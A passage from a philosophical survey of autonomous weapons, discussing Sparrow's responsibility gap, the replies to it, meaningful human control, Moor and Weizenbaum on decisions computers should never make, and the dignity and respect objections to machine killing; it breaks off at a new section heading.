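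He excluded the programmers for two reasons. They may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army takes on the risk. And a machine that learns may act on its experience as much as on its program. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The obvious alternative is the officer who ordered the attack. When artillery shells land in the wrong place, people hold the officer who ordered the barrage responsible because he accepted that risk. Sparrow agreed that this works for a weapon that is only unpredictable, but he thought it a strange way to treat a "smart" weapon, which armies buy because it hits the right targets more reliably. In his view, an autonomous weapon is different because it makes choices that its orders influence but do not determine. He admitted that the sense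 in which the machine "could" have chosen otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious".

This seems the weakest step. A weapon can be more accurate than artillery overall and still choose badly once in a hundred missions. An officer who knows that figure accepts the same kind of risk whether the error comes from a gust of wind or from a real decision by the machine. People also do not usually think that one agent's free choice clears everyone else. Someone who hires an assassin is fully responsible for the murder, even though the assassin could have refused. Sparrow's officer is less guilty because he neither intended nor expected the prisoners to be killed, and the machine's autonomy does little to reduce his guilt further.

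Sparrow spent longest on punishing the machine. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered and people took its suffering seriously. If they punished it for a bombing and later learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, they would have to feel that they had wronged the robot and owed it something. A machine like that would be a person in the moral sense, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a soldier's life at risk. Whether a machine could ever reach that point belongs to the debate about moral agency. Sparrow doubted it, and thought that even if one could, weapons would become too autonomous for their users to be held responsible long before then.

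Sparrow compared these machines to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, and the adults who send him do not control those decisions, yet the child does not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow argued that child armies are so frightening because they contain agents who choose whom to kill and cannot be held responsible for it. He said the problem was not unreliability, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height.

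Sparrow's conclusion was also more limited than readers often take it to be. Under his argument, an army can always name the officer to take the blame, but the officer would sometimes be answering for acts he had no control over. Deploying the machine is therefore unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who takes the blame.

### Does the machine decide anything?

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argued against the view behind the second, third and fourth premises. He thought it incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions and yet is not responsible for them. Either the weapon really decides, in which case it is responsible and the fourth premise fails, or the decisions belong to people and there is no responsibility gap. Robillard took the second view, and wrote that there are "no killer robots, just us" at the end of a post for the Oxford Uehiro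 Centre, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017).

Leveringhaus (2018) argued in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* that autonomous weapons carry out targeting decisions their human programmers have made. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, called them rather sophisticated tools and held that responsibility for using them is roughly the same as for existing "smart" weapons. Leveringhaus's description fits a munition like LOCAAS, whose designers stored descriptions of missile launchers and tanks in it before launch. It fits the ambulance drone less well, because no programmer decided that vehicles travelling close together were targets.

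Robillard's two options also leave out Sparrow's best example. Ten-year-olds make decisions, and most people think they are not fully responsible for them. Perhaps machines could never be in that position, but Robillard needs an argument for that other than incoherence, since children show that the combination is possible. Sparrow can therefore keep his middle category, though he still has to show that a weapon would ever belong in it.

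### Putting the responsibility on commanders

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accepted that such gaps exist in civilian life. They cited the 1993 murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, they argued, nobody was fully morally responsible for his death. (An English court nevertheless convicted both boys of murder.) But they thought Sparrow had misread his own comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him arm the children it abducted in Uganda and neighbouring countries are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out.

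Kony wanted people killed, but Simpson and Müller argued that the point also holds when the task is permissible. Sending a learner driver out alone is negligent, and whoever gave her the keys is not excused because she was almost competent. Likewise, the people who armed a robot are not excused because it nearly understands the laws of war. This directly contradicts Sparrow's third premise.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich reached a similar result in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) by arguing from the commander's control. His claim covers cases in which the commander could really either deploy the weapon or leave it behind, and only deploying it carried the risk. Such a commander controls whether the machine picks a target at all, though not which one it picks. But Matthias required knowledge as well as control, and this argument shows only that the commander has control. If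 the drone had flown 5,000 missions without an error and passed every test, a commander who launched it again might have no reason to expect the ambulances.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) argued that responsibility can extend beyond the commander. Military hierarchies already divide responsibility between people at different levels and limit what each may do. He argued that if an autonomous weapon works within that system, its creators and its military and civilian superiors share responsibility for what it does. He therefore rejected the assumption, in the second and third premises, that each candidate must bear all of the responsibility or none of it.

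Sharing responsibility helps when several people each did something wrong. If a company tested its drone only in a desert, and an officer sent it to a town without asking about the tests, both are at fault, and together they may account for everything that happened. Sharing does not help if everyone acted reasonably, because then there is no blame to share. Armies also have reasons to pass blame down the ranks to whoever was on duty.

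Command responsibility, the legal doctrine that Schieman and others rely on, makes commanders answer for their subordinates' war crimes if they failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure this responsibility by dividing up the decision. There is also no guilty subordinate whose crime the commander failed to prevent, so a prosecutor might have to show that the bombing was a crime although nobody committed it.

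### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, conceded more to Sparrow than most critics did. They agreed that somebody must answer for every act in war, that programmers cannot answer for a truly autonomous robot, and that punishing an unfeeling machine is meaningless. They also agreed that it would be wrong simply to assign the blame to an officer, so they proposed asking someone to volunteer to take it. (Tonkens also asked, in other work, whether Kant's ethics would permit anyone to build a Kantian machine.)

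Champagne and Tonkens proposed that before anyone deploys such robots, a person of high rank, perhaps a general or a president, should sign a "blank check" accepting punishment for whatever the robots do. Her consent is supposed to make the punishment fair even if she did not cause the harm in any other way, just as a ship's captain takes the blame for officers whose mistakes she could not have prevented. If somebody forces her to sign, the agreement is void and the responsibility falls on whoever forced her. She would also get the credit when the robots did well. Champagne and Tonkens did not endorse the weapons, and held that nobody should deploy them if nobody will sign. They thought that people could willingly accept such terms in exchange for the prestige of high office, and suggested asking serving officers whether they would.

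Arkin's responsibility advisor, which requires an operator to type his name before a mission, looks like an early version of this. Champagne and Tonkens said that Arkin's design does not address Sparrow's problem, because it restricts the robot until ordinary human responsibility applies again. That is a fair philosophical criticism, though an army would presumably prefer to avoid the problem.

The proposal gives people a good reason to be careful, but it does not produce the responsibility that Sparrow's first premise requires. Suppose a father volunteers to serve his son's prison sentence. Even if he consents freely and understands the terms, he does not deserve the punishment. A general who signs for a weapon she has good reason to trust is in much the same position. If she had no such reason, she deserves blame for her recklessness in signing, which the contract only makes easier to prove.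 The proposal would also treat two equally reckless generals very differently if one general's robot happened to kill prisoners and the other's did not.

### How many wrongful deaths may a weapon cause?

In their other argument, Simpson and Müller rejected the first premise. They did not think somebody has to be to blame for every wrongful death, even in war.

Simpson and Müller began with the example of a bridge. The public authorities decide how strong it must be, weighing the cost of building it against the danger of collapse, and the engineers build to that standard. If the limit is five tons and a driver takes a seven-ton truck across, he is to blame if the bridge falls. If it falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, and probably the inspector is too. But if the worst rains in 300 years sweep the bridge away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the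 money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller called the required reliability the *tolerance level*.

A single failure does not always show whether a product meets its standard. Suppose the standard for an anti-malaria drug allows one patient in 1,000 to have hallucinations. If one man hallucinates, only the record of many patients can show whether the drug meets that standard. The company may owe him compensation without deserving blame for selling the drug. A weapon might have a similar standard, perhaps one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants. Governments would be to blame for failing to set a standard, engineers for failing to meet it, and officers for using the weapon outside its limits. If they all did their part, no one would be to blame for the remaining deaths.

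The people in the village never agreed to this, as Simpson and Müller knew, and unlike the patient they get no cure. To see when it is acceptable to impose a risk on such people, they borrowed two policies from the philosopher James Lenman and added two of their own. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying:

| Policy | Who bears the risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Everyone, at 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
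| E | Everyone, at 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million at 1 in 19 million, and 1 million at 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million at no risk, and 10 million at 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone, at 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but Simpson and Müller thought it objectionable because it makes a million people five times less safe than they were, for the benefit of the others. Under G the benefit is unequal, but everybody is safer than before. They thought autonomous weapons could be like G, because the army's own soldiers would face no danger and the civilians on the other side would face less than they would from human troops. H would be fairer, but it isn't available.

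Simpson and Müller drew two conditions from this. The civilians' risk of unjust death from a force that includes the robots must be lower than their risk from an all-human force, and it must be as low as is technologically feasible. Their slogan was "Regulate; don't ban," and they expected some weapons to meet both conditions, for example underwater or against armoured vehicles crossing a border.

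The argument is serious, and it makes good use of the statistical knowledge that Matthias dismissed. But it relies heavily on *r₁*. If a government starts a war only because robots make it easier, the villagers would otherwise have had peace, so the fair baseline is their risk in peacetime. Simpson and Müller listed the danger of easier wars as a separate objection, although it changes the value of *r₁* in their own condition. Somebody also has to measure both risks. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out, against critics who call such weapons unreliable, that reliability is not one simple quantity. That applies just as much to people who want to certify the weapons.

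In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) objected that the bridge comparison came close to begging the question. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the dispute is about what it means for a learning system whose behaviour depends on manufacturers, programmers and users together. "As low as technologically feasible" also sounds like a matter for engineers, who may honestly believe that they did all anyone could expect. Partly for this reason, English courts have moved away from letting doctors alone decide what counts as medical negligence.

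A tolerance level also fits Sparrow's own case poorly. Under Simpson and Müller's rule, bombing the surrendered column would count as one of the permitted failures. That is reasonable if the aircraft malfunctioned, but much less so if it decided to kill them, as in Sparrow's case. No army excuses soldiers for shooting prisoners because the murder rate that year was below one in a hundred. The tolerance level therefore works best alongside Robillard's claim that the machine decides nothing.

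### Four gaps and meaningful human control

So far the argument has been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci thought this too narrow, and distinguished four kinds of responsibility that can go missing. All four could be missing in the case of the ambulances:

| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | How it might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could have foreseen what the drone would learn |
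| Moral accountability | The people involved can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The officer cannot tell the survivors why the drone attacked |
| Public accountability | Public bodies can explain their conduct to a court or parliament | The contractor refuses to disclose how the software works |
| Active responsibility | People know their duty to prevent harm, and can and will carry it out | The engineers think safety is the army's job, and the army thinks it is theirs |

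A responsibility gap can open even when the machine does not learn, as happened with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. One kind of gap can also occur without another. Software that explains its decisions might help the officer answer the survivors, but an explanation a month after the attack does not mean that anyone could have prevented it. An officer can also deserve blame for using a weapon that nobody can explain, provided she knew that when she used it.

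Their remedy was *meaningful human control*. The phrase came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, where most people used it for some amount of human supervision. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in 2018, drawing on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The definition applies to the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations, and it has two conditions:

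- **Tracking:** the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design or use understands what the system can and cannot do, and also understands, and is able to live up to, his or her own role as someone who may have to answer for it.

The tracking and tracing conditions don't require anyone to press a button. A driverless vehicle might meet both without supervision if it stays in its own lane, with clear signs and few surprises. An operator might fail both even though he approves each strike, if he does so in two seconds based on an icon he cannot check. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci thought present-day battlefields were too hard for machines to interpret, and doubted that a system that reprograms itself could be shown to track anybody's reasons. The ambulance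 drone therefore fails on tracking, and it also fails on tracing if nobody understood how its target description might change.

They applied the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety operator in the car, who could have braked. Tracking also means considering other people, including the managers who wanted to test unfinished technology on public roads and the state officials who invited them in order to attract business. Tracing means checking whether the company had given the operator the training and motivation her job required. Blaming her alone could be scapegoating even if she was at fault.

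The difficulty is deciding whose reasons are "relevant". If a commander secretly wants prisoners dead and the aircraft kills them, it has responded to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can reply that the law's reasons count and his do not, but then somebody has to settle that question before anyone can say whether the system is under control. The account works better as a list of things to check before deployment than as a way of deciding who is responsible afterwards.

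More recently, Filler (2026) similarly argued in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that a system's unpredictability, which Matthias treated as a reason not to blame its users, does not excuse a commander who deploys it. The law does not require weapons to have intentions, but it does require commanders to foresee the effects of using them. On this view, people must not use a system in a setting where they cannot reliably understand it, and those who authorise such use are culpable for ignoring their duty to minimise harm. Filler added that a record of the options a system evaluated and rejected can make it easier to hold a commander to account.

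This is the best short answer to the gap, since it covers every weapon that an army knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. It doesn't cover the drone with 5,000 clean missions and thorough tests, whose failure may be nobody's fault, as with the bridge and the flood. But Sparrow objected only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and a weapon with that record would rarely do so.

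The problem of many hands also remains. The philosopher Seumas Miller has long understood collective responsibility as something that individuals hold jointly. He applies this idea to these weapons in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI. Miller ties collective responsibility to institutions, which seems right. Nissenbaum's programmers and managers could all blame one another because no institution had decided beforehand who had to check what.

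### Blame and compensation

The law can assign liability even if philosophers disagree about who is to blame. A legislature may decide that the manufacturer or the owner pays for every death a machine causes, however careful they were. Simpson and Müller pointed out that the law could demand perfect reliability from an autonomous weapon even if morality does not, because the threat of liability would push manufacturers and armies to make it safer. Champagne and Tonkens's blank check also makes more sense as a rule about who pays than about who is to blame, since people can fairly take on a debt they did nothing to deserve.

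Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warned against relying on liability rules alone. A rich company can treat damages as a cost of doing business, and a liability rule does nothing about reckless behaviour that hurts nobody. They were also wary of schemes that pay victims without finding fault, and of the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion that some robots might become "electronic persons" in law. A robot has no money unless people give it some, so such a status could let its owners decide in advance how much they could lose.

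Criminal punishment is harder to assign by rule. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and few people would accept a law that imprisoned officers for harm they had taken every reasonable step to avoid. A state can still owe reparations when its forces break the laws of war, even if no individual is guilty.

Under international human rights law, a remedy includes more than reparations. According to *Oxford Political Review*, victims should also be able to bring their case before an independent and impartial body, and the violence should stop. Under a no-fault rule, a government could pay the families of Sparrow's surrendered soldiers within a month and never find out why the aircraft attacked. The families would still not have the answer that Sparrow thought they were owed. A better rule would also make the government give the aircraft's records to an independent investigator,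 who might discover that somebody had known about the danger.

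## Are there decisions over life that no machine should make, however well it decides?

Some critics would refuse to let a machine decide whom to kill even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, and even if the law settled in advance who would pay compensation, explain what happened and stand trial when it killed the wrong people. They object to a machine making that decision at all, so better engineering cannot satisfy them. The objection is older than the debate about armed robots and was first raised against computers that might replace judges and psychiatrists.

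### Weizenbaum and Moor

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's statements into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in the program, and that some psychiatrists thought such programs might soon treat patients. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers could do them. He granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict in court, but he thought it would always be an outsider to human concerns and would reach its verdict on a basis that no human being should accept. He called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer.

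James Moor, who later sorted machines into four ethical kinds, gave a detailed reply in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979). He first asked whether computers make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, deciding is just arriving at a choice, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In a broad sense, it includes finding the options and weighing them. A coin toss can settle a question only in the narrow sense. Arthur Samuel's checkers program decided in the broad sense, because it looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and changed its scoring with experience. Moor did not think deciding had to be conscious, since people drive through heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

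He also distinguished the power to decide from the ability to do so. Many Americans may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election. People can likewise give a computer the power to decide. An autonomous weapon gets that power when somebody launches it, whether or not it has the ability.

Moor thought that a decision maker's ability should be judged by evidence, and that the right evidence depends on the kind of decision. Betting on horses has *clear standards* because the horse either wins or doesn't, so a gambler who keeps winning need not explain how. Grading essays has *fuzzy standards*. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are correct, so anyone judging the professor has to look at the reasons the professor gives for them.

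His main example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, often before the laboratory had identified the bacterium. It had over 200 rules linking sets of conditions to conclusions, and it could explain why it was asking for a test result and how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted its recommendations in 75 per cent of cases. Experts also reject one another's advice. In a blinded study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979, specialists found 65 per cent of MYCIN's treatment plans acceptable, compared with between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent for each of the five faculty specialists.

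Moor used these distinctions against Weizenbaum, who had not made clear what he meant by the "basis" of a decision. If Weizenbaum meant the computer's internal workings, they need not resemble a person's. A visiting doctor may treat a tribe's members better than any of them could, and a computer that cannot catch infections may still be very good at treating them. If he meant the reasons a computer could give, a future machine might cite detailed precedents or a better theory of justice than any judge has produced. Moor did not predict this, but he saw no proof that it was impossible.

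This answers the claim that a computer's reasons must always be bad, but it does not fully answer Weizenbaum, who had already granted that a computer's decisions could be correct. A man facing twenty years in prison may want the person who sentences him to understand what twenty years of a life are, and a computer's good record on past cases would not satisfy that wish.

### Three maxims and one limit

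Moor then tested three rules that sound sensible and rejected each of them:

- **Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.** Life would be worse if a computer told people which shoe to put on first. But if computers diagnosed illness far better than doctors, the lives saved would matter more than the doctors' enjoyment of their work.
- **Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently.** Some work, such as a very long space flight, may be so dull or dangerous that slightly worse decisions are a fair price for sparing people from it.
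- **Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.** If computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over, it would be better to stop people from taking over.

Moor's only limit was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which take priority, because we use them to judge every other decision. A computer that could change them might, for example, put the welfare of computers above that of people. Moor thought this limit ruled out very little, since people seldom change their basic goals.

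He did not want people to trust computers easily. He imagined a company announcing that its computer had decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer had only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. People have a continuing duty to ask what exactly the computer is competent at, how anyone has shown this, and why using it serves their values better than using a person. He expected economic pressure to discourage them from asking.

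The philosopher Arthur Kuflik developed this part of the argument in a 1999 article, "Computers in Control". He asked when handing authority to a computer is rational and when it amounts to abdication. He argued that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, in a person or a machine, as long as they keep responsibility for oversight. They must check from time to time that the expert is still doing what they authorised, and be ready to withdraw the authority. Such oversight is compatible with Moor's rejection of the third maxim, because a hospital can review a program's record every month without letting anyone overrule it at the bedside. It works less well for weapons because, although a month's mistakes in a hospital may be serious, a weapon could start a war within hours.

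Kuflik also thought that it sometimes matters who does a thing, not only how well it turns out. A computer might choose a better birthday present than a friend would, but the friend's thought is part of the present. The arguments of principle against machine killing treat the decision to kill somewhat similarly. They need to add a reason why a human should make that decision, because it is not obvious how the person killed benefits from the killer's attention.

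Moor had kept one limit, that people should reserve the choice of values for themselves. Deborah Johnson, who had called computers moral entities but not moral agents, argued in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025) that people cannot do this, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. Choosing antibiotics, MYCIN's field, provides an example. A powerful antibiotic may give this patient the best chance, but heavy use of it breeds resistant bacteria that will harm later patients. Any recommendation weighs this patient's interests against theirs, even if nobody mentions values.

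Moor's defenders could say that people wrote MYCIN's rules, so people chose the weights and the program only applied them. That is harder to say of a system that learns from examples, since the balance between present and future patients may come from the data without anyone having chosen it. Moor's wording adds to the difficulty, because his limit covers *priorities* among values as well as the values themselves. If that means only that a computer may not rewrite its general purpose, Johnson is right that the computer will still settle questions of value every day. If it means that a computer may not settle which value matters more in a hard case, it rules out a great deal, including judging how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth. On that reading Moor, who was open to computers making most decisions, would have to leave judgements of proportionality to people.

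### Does lawful killing need a human judgement?

In September 2009, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey, Robert Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Their mission statement proposed that machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, supplied a philosophical and legal basis for this. He distinguished the empirical question of whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. If critics rely only on the first, their case lasts until some clever programmer solves the problem. His argument on the second runs roughly as follows:

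1. Killing in war is lawful only if it satisfies discrimination, proportionality and military necessity.
2. Applying these principles takes interpretation and judgement, and the law gives human beings the duty to exercise them.
3. A machine that follows a program does not exercise this judgement, even if its results match those of a person who does.
4. A killing that no person has judged to be lawful is therefore arbitrary, and violates the right to life.

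Asaro supported the second step with the Red Cross's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking part in the fighting. Their act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be designed to help one side against the other. A farmer who shoots a soldier attacking his family causes serious harm directly, but he remains a protected civilian because he is defending them from unlawful violence. If he had shot the same soldier to help insurgents, he would have been a lawful target, even though a camera might record the same thing in both cases.

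That example shows that the judgement is difficult, which is an empirical point. Asaro's argument of principle comes in the third step, where he compared war with the courts. The right to due process is a right to question a rule and its application before people who can understand the objection. Judges make mistakes, but he held that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for one. Similarly, a pollster who predicted every result perfectly would still not have held an election, because the result gets its authority from the voters. Asaro thinks the authority to kill also depends on who makes the decision. Weizenbaum's complaint about judges lacked a reason, and this argument provides one.

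The comparison is weaker on the battlefield. An enemy soldier gets no hearing or appeal, whether a human or a machine shoots at him. An officer who orders artillery fire on a trench judges the trench as a target, usually without judging the individual men in it. If that is enough, an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against tanks in one valley for one hour may have made a sufficient judgement too. Asaro required a human decision in "each and every use of force", so whether the officer meets that requirement depends largely on whether the hour in the valley counts as one use of force or several.

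Asaro's standard also rules out some practices that keep a human in the loop, because it requires the person who decides to have enough time, training and information, and to be accountable. He wrote that someone who presses a button for each target in a stream may be "no better than an automaton", and he thought it irresponsible to design systems that put people in that position.

Asaro is right that the treaties assume combatants are human, but this is weak evidence that the drafters meant to exclude machines, since they had no other kind of combatant to consider. MacIntosh (2017) argued that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from deploying an obedient soldier, because in both cases a commander delegates to an agent he does not then directly control. Asaro can answer that only the soldier supplies human judgement at the moment of firing. That is true, but it restates the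 disagreement, because MacIntosh doubts that this difference matters.

### A death that nobody decides on

A year later, the argument reached the United Nations Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, asked the council to assume that armed robots could comply with the law and would save lives on average. He then asked whether it might still be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, and his question covered enemy fighters as well as civilians. If it was wrong, he wrote, that would be "an overriding consideration" that no technical competence could outweigh.

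Heyns believed that a person must make the decision to kill and bear the burden of each death, which a machine cannot do because it has neither morals nor a life of its own to lose. He pointed out that legal systems around the world avoid trying people in their absence, since important decisions about a person call for human contact. He also noted that leaders who had personally made the main military decisions founded the United Nations after two world wars, and he saw this as a result of making people answer for killing. However, the ruined cities and the fear of nuclear war may explain its founding at least as well.

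Heyns's argument about mercy is more persuasive. He feared that machines built to meet the minimum legal standard would never rise above it, whereas soldiers sometimes show grace and compassion. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had an enemy soldier in his sights but did not fire because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers as he ran. The laws of war permitted the shot, and a robot that applied them exactly would have taken it.

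An engineer could give the robot stricter rules than the law requires, such as never shooting at anyone who is running away. But no engineer would have thought of a rule for a man holding up his trousers, and Orwell spared him without one. Yet the freedom that let Orwell spare him also lets soldiers murder prisoners. A robot without that freedom would do neither, and nobody has counted how often soldiers spare an enemy or how often they murder a prisoner.

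Heyns (2017) later put the objection in terms of dignity, arguing that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force. He drew on the idea of a "dignified life" in the African human rights system. In this debate, dignity means roughly a person's standing as someone others must not treat as a mere object. A robot compares heat, shape and movement with a stored pattern, and no one considers at any point that the object is a man with a life of his own.

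Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic renewed this argument in April 2025, in *A Hazard to Human Rights*. They objected that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points and that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. They applied this argument to policing as well as war, and it is stronger for policing. A soldier in battle is a lawful target simply because he is a soldier, but a police officer may normally shoot only to stop an immediate threat to life. A suspect therefore has a claim to individual attention and to a chance to surrender.

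The complaint that machines treat people as data points also applies to many accepted weapons. A submarine crew that fires a torpedo at a sound never sees the sailors it kills. Human attention can also be worse than none. People who massacre their neighbours often know them by name, which hardly makes such a death preferable for the victims. The dignity argument therefore has to require the right kind of attention, which soldiers do not always give.

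### Respect for the enemy

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow started from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that even in war people must treat one another as persons. For Nagel, whatever a soldier does to an enemy must express an attitude towards that person, not just towards the situation. Killing can meet this condition if the soldier attacks the enemy as a combatant. Sparrow concluded that whether killing by an autonomous weapon can meet it depends on how one thinks of the weapon.

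If the robot does the killing, no person decides whether the victim should live or die, so the relationship between persons is missing. But the robot may be only a tool, in which case the relationship would be between the victim and the officer who launched it. The officer does not know who will die, but that does not seem to rule out such a relationship. An officer who lays a mine or fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know who will die either. Sparrow conceded that at least some of the autonomous weapons then in early development were probably tools in this sense.

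Sparrow therefore moved to an argument from convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity, even though it causes no suffering and societies differ on what counts as mutilation. Surveys found widespread revulsion at the idea of allowing robots to kill. If most people understand sending a robot to kill someone as an expression of contempt, then an officer who sends one treats the enemy with contempt, whatever she feels. Sparrow admitted that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but he thought it was enough to justify a treaty. He noted that chemical weapons, too, became unacceptable only after much argument.

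Sparrow's argument depends on why people feel the revulsion. If they feel it because they expect robots to shoot the wrong people, it should fade if the robots prove accurate. Only the revulsion of people who would object even to a perfectly accurate robot supports his argument. Moshkina and Arkin's survey did not separate these people from those who doubted that robots would follow the rules. Conventions also change, and the argument would lose its force if people grew used to armed robots. This is awkward for Sparrow because he wants to call these weapons evil in themselves.

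Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to Sparrow that there was no real difference in respect between these weapons and those that armies already use. If an army may send soldiers, and robots would cause fewer civilian deaths, they argued, sending the robots is consistent with respect. Taking trouble to spare a village is an ordinary way of showing respect for the people in it. Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), criticised a common explanation of why some weapons are evil in themselves, which is that nobody can use them lawfully. Even anti-personnel mines can guard a base without endangering civilians if they lie in a marked and fenced field, so a weapon that is evil in itself must be so for some other reason.

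Other critics have looked for that reason. The defence analyst Paul Scharre had argued that being killed by a machine is not a fundamentally different way to die. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* accepted this but called it beside the point. It argued that moral agents owe one another respect and a robot is not a moral agent, an objection that does not depend on death by robot being more horrible.

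Skerker, Purves and Jenkins gave a more precise account in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They proposed that soldiers on opposing sides have an implicit contract in which each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. A soldier cannot pass this permission on to a robot, so an officer who sends one breaks the contract and wrongs the enemy soldiers themselves. This explains how an enemy soldier could have a complaint even though he is a lawful target. But no soldier has signed such a contract, and many conscripts never chose to be soldiers. The account must also explain why the contract allows mines, which cannot understand the value of life and attack people whom no officer has picked out.

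In *Robots and Respect Revisited*, Sparrow has since widened the question from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations. This matters because software can suggest the targets, choose the weapons and set the timetable even when an officer approves every strike. If respect requires somebody to think of the target as a person, an officer who approves forty strikes in an hour may show no more respect than a robot would. A rule that only requires human approval would then not secure the respect these critics want to protect.

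### Judgement and the right reasons

Many early objections to autonomous weapons depended on faults that engineers might one day fix. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser considered this one of two defects in the existing case against the weapons, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they therefore looked for objections that would hold however much the machines improved, and proposed two.

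The first argument is that nobody can codify morality. Even philosophers who believe in moral rules think that people need judgement to apply them. John Stuart Mill held that hardly any rule of conduct is free of exceptions, and W. D. Ross said that a person facing conflicting duties can only study the situation until he forms an opinion about which is weightier. If good moral judgement requires more than following a list of rules, and a computer can only follow a list of rules, then a computer cannot exercise good moral judgement.

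The second half of this argument is open to doubt. Marcello Guarini's network produced plausible verdicts on new cases although nobody had given it any moral rules. Purves and his co-authors could reply that a trained network is still carrying out a formula. But in 1979 Moor answered a similar argument from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus by arguing that an activity that looks lawless at one level may be lawful at another. A person who sees at once that a joke is cruel is not aware of applying a rule, yet a computer may be able to copy the processes in her brain.

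Their other objection applies even to a machine that always does the right thing. They imagined a racist who joins the army in a just war because the invaders belong to an ethnic group he hates. He attacks only combatants and obeys every rule, but he does it for the pleasure of killing them. Most of us think there is something seriously wrong with what he does. They also imagined a sociopath who obeys the rules but is unmoved by any moral reason for them. A robot would resemble the sociopath, since it does not act for moral reasons either, and in their view does not act for reasons at all.

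The obvious reply is that real soldiers also kill out of hatred, boredom or ambition, and armies keep them as long as they obey the law. Purves and colleagues answered that knowing a few sociopaths will get through recruitment is different from adopting a policy of fighting wars with them. That answers the point about real soldiers, but part of the unease about the sociopath is surely that he might stop obeying the rules when it suited him. A robot that was certain to obey them would not give us that reason for unease, and if no other unease remained, the objection would depend on reliability after all.

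If the robot is the officer's tool, she may have launched it for excellent reasons, and the reasons behind the killing would be hers. This objection, like Sparrow's first, therefore depends on whether the robot is the killer or a tool, and it is strongest if the robot itself makes the decision.

The objection that machines kill without the right reasons has an odd result, which its proponents accepted. If an engineer improves a landmine so that it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, the improved mine chooses whom to kill, and does so without the right reasons. The objection therefore applies to it but not to the old mine that blew up children. The proponents held that the objection is always a reason against using an autonomous weapon, but that other reasons can outweigh it. They agreed that the improvement might still be worth making, because sparing civilians can matter more.

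### Ten lives in a town

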